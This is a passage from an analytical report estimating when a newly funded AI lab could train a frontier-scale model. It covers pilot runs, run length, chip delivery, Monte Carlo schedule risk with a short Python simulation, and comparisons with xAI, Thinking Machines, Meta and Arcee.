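While suppliers build the cluster, the lab has to hire a team and prepare the run. Preparing the data is itself a large project. Arcee's partner DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large. A baseline run with a trillion active parameters would need 83 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Arcee used in total.

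Researchers choose a model's size and the amount of training data by training many small models and extrapolating. For Llama 3, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. From these it calculated that a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP should train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, and it settled on 405 billion. Meta's forecast of the model's score on one benchmark was only slightly too low.

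The largest of these tests was 3,800 times smaller than the final run. At the same ratio, the hypothetical lab's largest test would take 1,000 rented B200s only two days. But Meta also used its earlier Llama 2 models to forecast benchmark scores, and a new lab has no earlier models of its own.

Extrapolation also doesn't reveal every problem that appears at scale. Arcee trained two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, partly to validate its method before training Trinity Large. The large model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called *experts*. Its first few runs began well, but then the tokens were spread so unevenly that some experts stopped being useful. Lowering the learning rate and making two other changes helped only for a while.

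Arcee had little time left, so its engineers made six changes at once, and the training became stable. The changes included adding a balancing method that they had tried briefly at very small scale, doubling the number of layers without experts, and switching from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Nobody knows which change solved the problem. The smaller models may not have revealed the problem because they had 128 experts per layer and used eight for each token, while Trinity Large had 256 and used four. A pilot is most informative if it keeps the proportions, numerical precision and software of the final run.

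A first-time lab should therefore increase the size of its runs in steps. The table shows one possible series for the baseline run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming B200s at 35 per cent utilization and the November rent of $9.52 an hour.

| Size of pilot | B200s | Days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 | 7 | $2 million |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4,000 | 18 | $17 million |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16,000 | 46 | $168 million |

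All three together use 11 per cent as much compute as the final run. If the lab instead started with the final run and it failed after 30 days, the lab could lose up to $0.5 billion of compute at the same rent. The researchers would also have to look for the cause while tens of thousands of chips were idle or repeating the same error.

The third pilot needs far more chips than a lab can rent at short notice, so it could be the first job on the new cluster. The 57,000 B300s ready on 1 April 2028 would finish it in 13 days, and the pilot would also test the storage and network at full size. If the researchers then took a month to study the results, the final run would start in mid-May instead of April.

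Research can delay the run even without this last pilot. In the worked example, preparation begins on 1 February 2027 and the cluster is ready 14 months later. Research that takes nine months would finish five months before the cluster is ready, but research that takes longer than 14 months would delay the run. Interconnects interviewed Arcee's team about building a group that can train such models in six months, but Arcee's Trinity Large used only about 1/380 of the baseline run's compute. Nine months seems realistic only if several of the founders have recently run training at close to this scale, and 12 to 15 months is a safer estimate for any other lab. People with that experience do join new labs, and one of Salpekar's co-authors now works at Thinking Machines.

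The risk is greatest for a lab that gets its chips quickly. Suppose it takes over a third of Colossus 1 on 1 April 2027, but its researchers aren't ready until 1 November. At SpaceX's original rate, those seven months would cost $2.9 billion. The researchers could use the chips for experiments, but probably couldn't run enough useful ones to justify that cost.

### How long the run should last

The lab can finish the same run with fewer chips if it trains for longer, up to Epoch AI's limit of about nine months. That limit is 1/*g*, where *g* is the yearly rate at which chips and methods together improve. The reason is that, with a fixed sum for chips and a fixed deadline, delaying a run of *L* years by a short time *d* costs a fraction *d*/*L* of the training time but makes the rest more productive by a fraction *gd*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

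*gd* > *d*/*L*, or *L* > 1/*g*.

In 2022, Epoch AI put the limit at about 15 months. It assumed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result 1.7-fold a year and that hardware performance for the same price improved about 1.3-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.54 and 0.28, which add up to a *g* of 0.82. Epoch AI later raised its estimate for methods to threefold a year, which accounts for almost all of the fall from 15 months to 8.6.

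Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, training time would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The exact length of the run matters little near the optimum. With the same spending on chips and the same deadline, a 180-day run achieves 94 per cent as much as one of 8.6 months, and a 100-day run achieves 71 per cent. This comparison counts the chips as worthless after the run, which favors long runs. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, written in 2023, makes this criticism and tests the theory on 95 training runs. The longest lasted six months, which is within the limit, but the chips used were on average 2.5 years old. If researchers had been timing their runs to get the best hardware, they would have used newer chips.

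A second objection is that a lab can upgrade during a run. Epoch AI already allows for part of this, because it thinks engineers can add newly bought chips during the run, so a growing budget is no reason to delay the start. Hardware progress is still a reason to delay, because a lab that waits to buy gets better chips. If the lab could also adopt every new method during the run, only the hardware rate would remain in the formula, and the limit would rise to 40 months.

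Some methods are easier to change during a run than others. Arcee introduced a new way of mixing documents late in the Trinity Large run and upgraded its training software to train 5 per cent faster. Changing the number of layers or experts is harder, because the parameters learned so far no longer fit the model. A limit somewhat above nine months is therefore plausible, but one of 40 months isn't. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's technology chief, told VentureBeat that pretraining on the older Hopper chips would have taken two to three months instead of 33 days, and that a new generation of models would have been out by the time it finished.

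Both 100 and 180 days are within Epoch AI's limit. The table below compares them for the baseline run. The waiting times apply to a lab that buys H100s out of its own budget and uses 80 per cent of them for the run.

| | 100 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed | 167,000 | 93,000 |
| B200s needed | 73,000 | 41,000 |
| Purchase price of the H100s | $10 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Time to pay for them at $5 billion a year | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
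| Time to pay for them at $20 billion a year | 7.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Time between failures at Llama 3's rate, H100s | 18 minutes | 33 minutes |

The longer run is clearly better for the $5 billion lab. It takes 80 days more, but the lab has enough chips for it 13 months sooner, so it finishes almost 11 months earlier. The longer run saves the $20 billion lab only about three weeks. If someone else has already installed the chips, the 100-day run finishes first, provided the lab can keep the larger cluster working. If recovering from each failure takes 10 minutes, the larger cluster would lose 55 per cent of its time and the smaller one 31 per cent.

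### From pretraining to release

The 100-day estimate is based on 35 per cent utilization throughout, but utilization is lower during reinforcement learning. If a fifth of the baseline run's FLOP goes to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilization, the 167,000 H100s need 150 days, with 80 for pretraining and 70 for reinforcement learning. The 180-day version grows to about 270 days, slightly more than Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months. A lab planning a lot of reinforcement learning should therefore choose a cluster closer to the larger size.

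More chips can't speed up all of the work after pretraining. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared answers from the latest models, and Meta used their judgments and newly generated examples for further training. A round couldn't begin until the previous round's models were ready.

Arcee had used most of its time on the cluster for pretraining, so it released only a lightly post-trained preview of Trinity Large in January 2026. The reasoning version followed at the beginning of April, according to DataNorth's *Arcee AI Releases Trinity-Large-Thinking as Open Source* (2026). That gap of two to three months was longer than the 33 days of pretraining. A better-funded lab could work faster but would also aim for a more capable model.

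In the worked example, the chips that arrive late can shorten reinforcement learning. The 57,000 B300s ready on 1 April 2028 would finish pretraining in 103 days, on 13 July, and would need another 90 days for reinforcement learning, until 11 October. But by mid-July over 90,000 of the 100,000 chips ordered would be usable, and with those the lab could finish in early September. The extra chips are useful for reinforcement learning because many chips can generate separate attempts at the same time.

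The lab then has to test the model for errors and dangerous capabilities, correct what it finds, and prepare the system that will serve users. If this takes one to two months, which is an assumption, not a measured average, the release falls in October or early November 2028. Testers can begin on checkpoints before training ends, but they have to repeat the important tests on the finished model. A serious problem could require more training.

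## Combining the steps into a dated estimate with its uncertainty

If the hypothetical lab finds a hall that already has power, the approximate times are two months to sign contracts, six to nine to receive the chips, two to three to install and test them, and three to six for the run. Training then starts 10 to 14 months after 1 January 2027, between November 2027 and March 2028, and ends 13 to 20 months after that same date. If the lab first has to build a site, one to two years of construction replace the delivery time, because the chips arrive during construction. Training then starts after 16 to 29 months, between May 2028 and June 2029.

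The dates for the powered hall are too early because six to nine months is only the wait for the first chips. Getting enough chips to train on takes longer, and the sum doesn't include any extra time the researchers may need to be ready.

### Better figures for each step

The cheapest sensible version of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP lasts 180 days and needs about 41,000 B300s. If chips arrive at the pace assumed for the 100,000-chip order, the lab has enough of them 16 weeks after the first delivery, for a total wait of 10 to 13 months. A larger cluster doesn't finish the run sooner, because the 73,000 chips for a 100-day run take 28 weeks to arrive after the first delivery. That run starts nearly three months later and finishes at about the same time. The richer lab can finish the smaller run sooner only if it persuades its supplier to ship faster.

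A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 180 days needs 410,000 B300s, which cost about $28 billion. The closest precedent is Anthropic's $34.5 billion order of leased TPUs, which is due to arrive over a little more than a year. A newcomer should probably allow 12 to 18 months between the first and last chip deliveries, for a total of 18 to 27 months.

Two to three months for installation and testing is also optimistic. In October 2026 Jensen Huang said that four to five months pass between the arrival of equipment and its first useful output, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. He was describing data centers that serve customers, and a training cluster has to pass harder tests. A new lab would also benefit from running a large pilot on it first. Two to five months is a better range.

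Nvidia wants to cut this step to about a month with DSX POD, a design in which its partners assemble and test Vera Rubin systems inside containers before shipping them. Nvidia claims deployment would take as little as 14 days instead of six months. TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'* notes that the 14-day figure applies only to sites that already have power, cooling and networking. The first units are due in early 2027 and contain only Rubin chips, so a lab that orders B300s can't plan on them.

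For the smaller run, one to two years is still a fair range for the first building of a new site. The larger run needs about 0.8 gigawatts. Epoch AI now puts the typical time for a gigawatt site at 2.1 years, and the slowest such site in its data takes 3.6 years, so 2 to 3.6 years is a fair range for a first-time builder.

Construction times and commissioning times can overlap. The 150 days that Epoch AI allows between a finished roof and a working building include installing the racks and connecting the network, so adding the full commissioning time to a construction time from that data counts some work twice. The handover dates of the Stargate buildings come before this work, so an estimate based on those dates should include the full commissioning time.

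The run itself takes six months, or nine if a fifth of the compute goes to reinforcement learning at low utilization.

### Dates and budgets

The 180-day version of the smaller run needs about 80 megawatts. At the prices IREN and Nscale agreed in 2026, a long contract for that much capacity costs $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion a year. Building and equipping a site costs $4 billion to $5 billion. For the larger run, each figure is ten times as large. The next table combines these costs with the dates.

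| Run (FLOP) and route | Training starts | Training ends | $5 billion a year | $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶, powered hall | March to September 2028 | September 2028 to June 2029 | can pay | can pay |
| 5 × 10²⁶, new site | May 2028 to August 2029 | November 2028 to May 2030 | can pay, with about a year's budget | can pay |
| 5 × 10²⁷, powered hall | November 2028 to November 2029 | May 2029 to August 2030 | **cannot pay** | can pay, on a long contract |
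| 5 × 10²⁷, new site | May 2029 to March 2031 | November 2029 to December 2031 | **cannot pay** | **cannot pay** without lenders |

It is doubtful that even the $20 billion lab could do the larger run in a powered hall. The contract would take 44 to 64 per cent of its budget at prices from before the latest increases. The largest contract compared earlier, Nscale's, covers 460 megawatts, which is too little for the run, though it would be enough if 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed. To build its own site, the lab would have to spend more than two years' entire budget on the site and its chips, leaving nothing for experiments.

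Even the smaller lab may not find a powered hall. Nebius's chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, said in October 2026 that he expected the company to sell all the capacity it will open in 2027, and that 2028 could be similar (고, *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*). He has an interest in customers signing early, but if he is right, a lab that delays signing by a few months may fall in the second row of the table instead of the first.

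### A range and a reason for each input

The ranges in the table come from adding all the low figures and then all the high ones. The ends of each range are possible but unlikely, since the steps will rarely all go well or all go badly. Planners of large construction projects have the same problem. The *Schedule Assessment Guide* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal projects, sets out methods that also work for a training run.

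The usual method starts by estimating the shortest plausible, most likely and longest plausible duration of each step. Each estimate should have a reason that someone else can check. The following figures, in months, are for the smaller run in a powered hall.

| Step | Low | Likely | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1 | 2 | 4 | a new company may have to find a guarantor |
| Enough chips, after signing | 7 | 11 | 17 | first chips after three months to a year, then four to five months of instalments |
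| Research preparation, from funding | 10 | 13 | 18 | one month to hire, 9 to 15 to prepare, and time to repeat a failed pilot |
| Installation, testing, large pilot | 2 | 3 | 6 | experienced or first-time operator |
| Final run | 3.3 | 6 | 9 | 100 days, 180 days, or 270 with much reinforcement learning |

The high figures are further from the likely ones than the low figures are, because a delivery that usually takes 11 months can come 12 months late but not 12 months early.

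The lab starts training when it has both the chips and a settled method, and has then tested the cluster:

start = max(contracts + chips, research) + installation.

With the likely figures, the chips and the researchers are both ready in month 13 and training starts in month 16, on 1 May 2028. That date is much too early to be a best guess. If each duration follows a *triangular distribution*, whose probability rises in a straight line from the low figure to the likely one and then falls the same way to the high one, the lab has only about an 8 per cent chance of starting by then, and the median start is in mid-July.

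GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* reports a similar result for building a house. The ordinary schedule gave 10 February as the completion date. A simulation with a range of durations for each activity gave that date a 7 per cent chance and put the expected completion at 25 February. A builder who wanted to be 70 per cent sure would have had to promise 2 March.

### Why parallel tracks finish late

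Long high ends explain part of the difference, and the rest comes from the parallel tracks, an effect planners call *merge bias*. If the chips and the research each have a 50 per cent chance of being ready by month 9, and the two are independent, the chance that both are ready is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, the lab has to wait for at least one of them.

A step is less likely to start on time when it depends on more tracks. In an example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, each track has a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time, so the next step has a 36 per cent chance of starting on time with two tracks and a 22 per cent chance with three. The same guide describes a US Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging activities. The program had identified only one risk for a schedule with 3,920 activities left.

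A new lab's tracks include at least chips, site and research. Because the run needs all of them, a late run can still be likely even when each manager truthfully reports that their own track will probably be on time.

The multiplication assumes that the tracks are independent. If one event decided whether two tracks were on time, the chance of both being on time would stay at 50 per cent. For chips and research, the chance is probably close to 25 per cent, since delays at TSMC have little effect on how fast researchers settle on a training method. Chips and site are more closely linked, because the same construction boom strains the supply of both.

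### Shortages and correlation

Two inputs are *correlated* if one tends to be high when the other is. Chip prices and delivery times are the most important example here, and both were high for the B300 in November 2026.

Scarce memory is one common cause. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* cites a TrendForce forecast that supply will stay tight through 2027. One high-memory Nvidia workstation card has almost doubled in price since its launch in March 2025, from $8,565 to $16,000. Large companies can protect themselves with long-term agreements, but start-ups have less bargaining power, so a shortage would probably hurt the hypothetical lab more than its established competitors.

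A simulation that draws chip price and delivery time separately produces many cases in which chips are scarce but cheap, or plentiful but expensive, and too few in which the lab both pays more and waits longer. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* warns that ignoring correlation makes the range too narrow and gives "a false sense of confidence".

Correlation between steps changes the extremes of the estimate more than the middle. When GAO added a strong correlation between related trades to the house example, the 50th percentile moved by a day. The 80th percentile moved from 4 March to 9 March, which is the date by which the builders finish in 80 per cent of simulated cases. The effect is small for a house that takes weeks to finish, but it grows as the steps get longer.

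A correlation coefficient is hard to estimate without data, and there is very little data on new AI labs. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* describes a simpler approach. The planner names a cause, such as a chip shortage, and estimates how likely it is and how much it would multiply the duration of each step it affects. Whenever the cause occurs in a simulated case, it affects all of those steps, so their durations become correlated without the planner choosing a coefficient.

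Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the shortage gets worse and makes deliveries take 1.5 times as long. Both figures are judgments that a reader can change. In the simulated cases where the shortage gets worse, the price per chip-hour should also rise by about half, which shrinks the run the lab can afford.

Funding and chip supply may be negatively correlated. If demand for AI fell, chips would become cheaper and arrive sooner, but investors and lenders might withdraw. The bond yields of the specialist AI cloud CoreWeave were already approaching 15 per cent in October, according to Asianet Newsable, while chips were still scarce. The lab should therefore be wary of counting on a glut, because it might be unable to pay for the chips by then.

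### Long tails

A triangular distribution rules out delays longer than its high figure, but real delays can exceed it. In a recent example involving printed circuit boards, TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* reports that lead times had doubled for many of one manufacturer's products and that some orders took up to 30 months. This is one unnamed supplier's account of its slowest orders, so 30 months shouldn't be used as the typical wait. The estimate should still allow for a wait that long, because a rack that lacks one board can't be shipped.

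Government decisions can have the same effect. Chen reports that during the November pause in deliveries to Southeast Asia, buyers did not know when shipments would resume. A supplier interviewed a month earlier would not have given a range that included the pause.

Building the site can also take much longer than planned. The delays SynMax saw in its satellite images were often longer than three months, according to InfoCom's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα έργα data center απειλούν την ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a *Financial Times* analysis. Builders couldn't find enough electricians and pipe fitters, and competition for them raised labor costs by up to 30 per cent. A lab building in 2027 has to hire from the same pool of workers.

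A forecaster can include such cases by replacing the triangular distribution with a log-normal one, which has no upper limit, or by adding each rare event as a separate risk with its own probability. The second method takes more work, but it also shows which risks the lab might reduce, for instance by not building in a country that may need an export license.

### A simulation to run

The following program in Python does all of this for the smaller run in a powered hall. It needs only the free library NumPy.

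```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
n = 50_000

def tri(low, likely, high):
    return rng.triangular(low, likely, high, n)

shortage = rng.random(n) < 0.30
contract = tri(1, 2, 4)
chips    = tri(7, 11, 17) * np.where(shortage, 1.5, 1.0)
research = tri(10, 13, 18)
install  = tri(2, 3, 6)
run      = tri(3.3, 6, 9)

start = np.maximum(contract + chips, research) + install
end   = start + run
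print(np.percentile(start, [10, 50, 80, 90]))
print(np.percentile(end,   [10, 50, 80, 90]))
```

The program draws 50,000 values for each duration, calculates the start and end of training in every case, and prints four percentiles in months after 1 January 2027. A spreadsheet with a few thousand rows, one for each case, can do the same. The next table gives the approximate start dates, with and without the risk of a worse shortage.

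| Percentile of the start date | No worse shortage | 30 per cent risk of a worse shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | early May 2028 | mid-May 2028 |
| 50th | mid-July 2028 | mid-August 2028 |
| 80th | early September 2028 | mid-November 2028 |
| 90th | early October 2028 | late January 2029 |

Accounting for a possible shortage makes the median start date about a month later and the 90th percentile almost four months later. The lab then has an 80 per cent chance of starting the run between mid-May 2028 and late January 2029. The median finish date is in February 2029, with an 80 per cent chance of finishing between November 2028 and August 2029.

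For a new site, the program needs another line, `site = tri(12, 16, 30)`, and the formula for the start must use `np.maximum(chips, site)` instead of `chips`. The median start is then in mid-February 2029, with an 80 per cent range from October 2028 to July 2029. The chip shortage matters less here because the chips usually arrive before the building is ready. These figures assume that the lab already has land and a secure source of power. If it doesn't, the time needed to find them has to be added before the construction time.

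The right percentile depends on the consequences of a wrong estimate. An investor comparing several labs can use the median. A lab deciding how long to rent a cluster, or how much money to keep in reserve, should use the 80th or 90th percentile. A regulator who wants to be ready before the run begins should use the 10th.

Simulations can also be too pessimistic. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a hospital in Las Vegas that the Department of Veterans Affairs planned to accept by 29 August 2011. GAO interviewed 14 experts, simulated 20 risks and concluded that acceptance was realistic between 1 March and 17 May 2012, the 50th and 80th percentiles. The department accepted the building on 14 December 2011, three and a half months after the planned date but two and a half months before the simulated median. That date fell between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the simulation.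 One project can't show whether the method is biased, and the forecast may have led managers to deal with some of the risks. Still, a lab should update its ranges whenever a step finishes.

### Which input matters most

A simple way to see how much each input affects the estimate is to move it from its low to its high figure while keeping the others at their likely figures. With every input at its likely figure, the estimate is month 16.

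| Input | Range, months | Training starts in month |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1 to 4 | 16 to 18 |
| Enough chips | 7 to 17 | 16 to 22 |
| Research preparation | 10 to 18 | 16 to 21 |
| Installation, testing, pilot | 2 to 6 | 15 to 19 |

Late chip delivery would change the start date most, but getting the chips four months sooner wouldn't bring it forward, because the lab would still be waiting for its researchers. Faster research alone doesn't help either. If both go as well as they can, training starts in month 13. Changing one input at a time misses gains like this, so it is worth changing parallel steps together as well.

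Installation is the only step where saving time brings the start of the training run forward by the same amount. A lab can shorten installation by paying an experienced company to run the cluster.

For a lab that builds its own site, construction affects the start date more than any other step. It could take 12 to 30 months, which puts the start of the training run between month 17 and month 35. Better information about the building's power connection would therefore narrow the estimate more than better information about chips.

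In a simulation, the equivalent test is to remove one risk at a time and see how much earlier the lab starts. GAO did this for the hospital so that managers could deal first with the risks that added the most days. For the powered hall, comparing the results with and without a shortage shows that a firm delivery date in the contract saves about a month in the median case and almost four months at the 90th percentile. A lab can use these figures to decide how much extra to pay for the guarantee.

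### Uncertainty in the size of the run

The size of the run the lab can afford is uncertain too, and it can be expressed in months. Errors in a product combine by their logarithms. If the inputs are independent, the logarithm of the total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual logarithms. For four inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction, that is

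√4 × ln 2 = ln 4,

or a factor of 4. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the factor would be 16, but for independent inputs that is rare.

When frontier runs grow fivefold a year, they take ln 4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months, to grow fourfold. An outsider who misjudges the size of a lab's run by a factor of 4 therefore places the lab about 10 months too far ahead or behind. The same misjudgment produces a larger dating error if growth is slower. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold a year. If the largest runs grow only that fast, they take 14 months to grow fourfold.

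The size of a run that one year's budget pays for is

budget × share for the run ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization.

The next table gives ranges for the four uncertain inputs on B200s.

| Input | Range | Factor either side of the middle | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for the final run | 10 to 23% | 1.5 | the three companies with estimates |
| Price per B200-hour | $3 to $9.52 | 1.8 | long contract or November rent |
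| Utilization | 20 to 45% | 1.5 | from a small first attempt to slightly above Llama 3 |
| Gain from 8-bit arithmetic | 1 to 2 times | 1.4 | none to the full theoretical gain |

Each middle value is the geometric mean, the square root of low times high. With all four inputs at their middle values, the $5 billion lab can afford a run of 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly the smaller target. The combined uncertainty is a factor of 2.4, so the range runs from 2 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷. For the $20 billion lab, the middle is 2 × 10²⁷ and the range is 0.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁷. The larger target of 5 × 10²⁷ is just above that range, so the lab would have to spend more than usual on the final run or have several inputs turn out better than their middle values.

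The price has the widest range, and recent forecasts give little reason to narrow it. In autumn 2025, the software company Cast AI expected chip prices to fall sharply within a few quarters. It noted that one H100 rental instance was already 88 per cent cheaper than in January 2024, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*. But rents rose through 2026. Like many forecasts, Cast AI's extended the trend of the previous two years. For a lab that signs in 2027, the price could be above or below the range.

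A lab's runs in a given year all have the same price and utilization, so anyone estimating their total size should draw each value once and use it for every run, as Denain and Wu did.

If the lab is aiming at a tenth of the frontier, the size of the run it needs depends on when it starts. In mid-August 2028, the median start, a tenth of the largest run would be about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at threefold growth and 7 × 10²⁷ at fivefold. The $20 billion lab would exceed that in its middle case if growth is threefold, but would fall short even at the top of its range if growth is fivefold. The $5 billion lab would fall short at either rate. The growth of the frontier therefore matters more than any delivery time when the target is a share of the frontier.

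### Common errors

A lab needs much more money than the rental price of the run. At long-contract prices, the chip-hours for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $0.5 billion, but nobody offers only those hours at that price. Five years of 80 megawatts costs $4.4 billion at IREN's price, and six years costs $7.7 billion at Nscale's. Experiments also cost several times as much as the run. A lab that has raised $0.5 billion therefore can't do the run, even though the formula implies that it can.

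Adding up the durations of steps that run in parallel makes the estimate too late. The likely durations for the powered hall add up to 35 months, but if every step takes its likely time, the run ends in month 22, because the research runs alongside the contracts and deliveries. Counting only the longest track makes the estimate too early, because it ignores merge bias, the extra delay to expect when the run must wait for whichever track finishes last.

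Assuming that the size of a frontier run stays fixed makes a slow lab look closer to the frontier than it would be. Over the roughly 19 months before the median start date, the largest runs would grow about sixfold if they grow threefold a year, or 13-fold if they grow fivefold a year. Forecasters should record the date their target size applies to, and recalculate the size for the date on which the lab would start.

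Finally, chips and data centers can arrive long after they are ordered or announced. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies ordered about 6 million of one Nvidia chip but expected only some tens of thousands within four months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. Huang had presented the NVL144 rack only three months before SemiAnalysis reported its delay, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. Developers had scheduled more than 25 gigawatts of American data centers for 2027 but were building less than 10, according to Sightline Climate figures cited in Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*. An estimate should therefore count chips only from the day they work in a powered building, and apply the full range of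 delays to any announced site that is still unfinished.

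## Checking the estimate against labs that have tried

In the simulation for a powered hall, the hypothetical lab's median start is about 19 months after funding, and its median finish is about 25 months after funding. Several real labs have started from scratch or rebuilt themselves since 2023. Developers rarely publish when a run began, so the following table uses release dates, which come weeks or months after training ends.

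| Lab | Founded or rebuilt | Money | First large compute | First large model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the largest run then known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | nearly $10 billion for hardware in Colossus's second phase | over 100,000 H100s, 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | the largest itself |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | about $8 billion raised | Vera Rubin access, July 2026 | none known | – | – |
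| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion raised, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | rented GB300s, by 2026 | Inkling, July 2026 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1/45 |
| Meta's rebuilt lab | mid-2025 | Meta's own | Meta's existing clusters | Muse Spark, April 2026 | not public | – |
| Arcee AI | – | – | 2,048 B300s | Trinity Large, January 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/380 |

Only xAI is known to have trained a model as large as the largest of its day. Thinking Machines and Arcee released models sooner after they began, but trained them with far less compute.

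Meta's case is useful because the lab didn't have to wait for chips. It released Muse Spark about ten months after its reorganization, whereas research preparation alone takes 10 to 18 months in the simulation. A new lab can't assume that ten months would be enough, because Meta kept some of its staff, data and training code, and nobody outside Meta knows how large the Muse Spark run was. Still, Meta's timeline suggests that an experienced team should plan on the lower half of the research range.

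Safe Superintelligence has raised more than the other young labs in the table, but there is almost no public evidence to check the estimate against. It got access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform 25 months after its founding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Getting access doesn't mean it had a working cluster, and it may have used other chips before. It could also have trained a large model without announcing it.

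### xAI and the 122 days

xAI first tried to work with Oracle's cloud for Grok 3, according to Epoch AI, and then bought its own chips because it expected to train and release the model sooner that way. The decision paid off because the company built Colossus in 122 days.

That speed would help less in 2027, when chips would take longer to arrive. Early in 2024, an H100 order took about three to four months, roughly as long as the construction of Colossus. If the hypothetical lab signed its contracts on 1 February 2027 and built as quickly, its site would be ready at the beginning of June, but its first B300s would arrive two to five months later.

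At 35 per cent utilization, 100,000 H100s would need about five months to perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Construction and training therefore account for about nine of the roughly 24 months between xAI's founding and the release of Grok 3. In the rest of that time, the company hired its researchers, raised money and trained two smaller generations of Grok. The hypothetical lab's schedule includes only pilot runs instead of those two generations.

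In the simulation, the shortest plausible time from signing a contract to the end of training is just over 12 months. xAI took about three months less if it ordered its chips on the day construction began, but it probably ordered them earlier. xAI's time from founding to release was about the same as the simulation's median time from funding to the end of training. The agreement is encouraging, but unlike most labs, xAI had a founder who could raise billions of dollars quickly.

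### Thinking Machines and the size of Inkling

Thinking Machines is the best-documented case among the labs founded since xAI. Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and founded the company five months later.

| Event | Date | Months after founding |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | February 2025 | 0 |
| $2 billion seed round at a $12 billion valuation | July 2025 | 5 |
| Tinker, a paid service for customizing open models | October 2025 | 8 |
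| Agreement with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt | March 2026 | 13 |
| Google Cloud agreement for GB300 systems | April 2026 | 14 |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 17 |
| First Vera Rubin systems due | early 2027 | 23–25 |

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). The company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Multiplying the active parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining compute. That is about half of what GPT-4 took more than three years earlier, and about 1/45 of the estimate for Grok 4.

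Grok 4 was a year old by then, so the true gap was probably wider. If the largest runs grew three- to fivefold in that year, they reached 1.5 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 135 to 225 times Inkling's compute.

The sum leaves out reinforcement learning, but even if that doubled the total, Inkling would have used less than a twentieth as much compute as Grok 4. Thinking Machines also generated training data with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the sum leaves out the compute behind that model. Accounts differ on when Thinking Machines used Kimi. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines debuts Inkling, a giant open model* (2026) places it at the start of training, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places it in the final phase. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* is the most specific, reporting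 that Kimi helped produce some of the early post-training data, before large-scale reinforcement learning began. The company plans to use only its own post-training data for its next model.

Thinking Machines said it developed Inkling from scratch in less than nine months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). That would mean work began no earlier than mid-October 2025, nine months before the release and the same month Tinker appeared. The company's *Training Data Documentation* dates its first collection and use of data for model development to 2025. This fits the claim, but some of that data work may have come before the nine months.

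The Next Web compares the nine months with the roughly five years that OpenAI took to release and earn money from a product, and with Anthropic's three. The comparison is unfair because the OpenAI and Anthropic figures start at each company's founding, while the nine months do not. Thinking Machines released Tinker eight months after its founding and Inkling after 17. Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines also began when the methods for training such a model were widely known.

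The company still moved fast, preparing a run, carrying it out and post-training the model in nine months. Like the Meta case, this supports the lower half of the research range for a team with experience at a leading lab. It supports that estimate less strongly for a run 45 times larger, where more can go wrong and each pilot takes longer.

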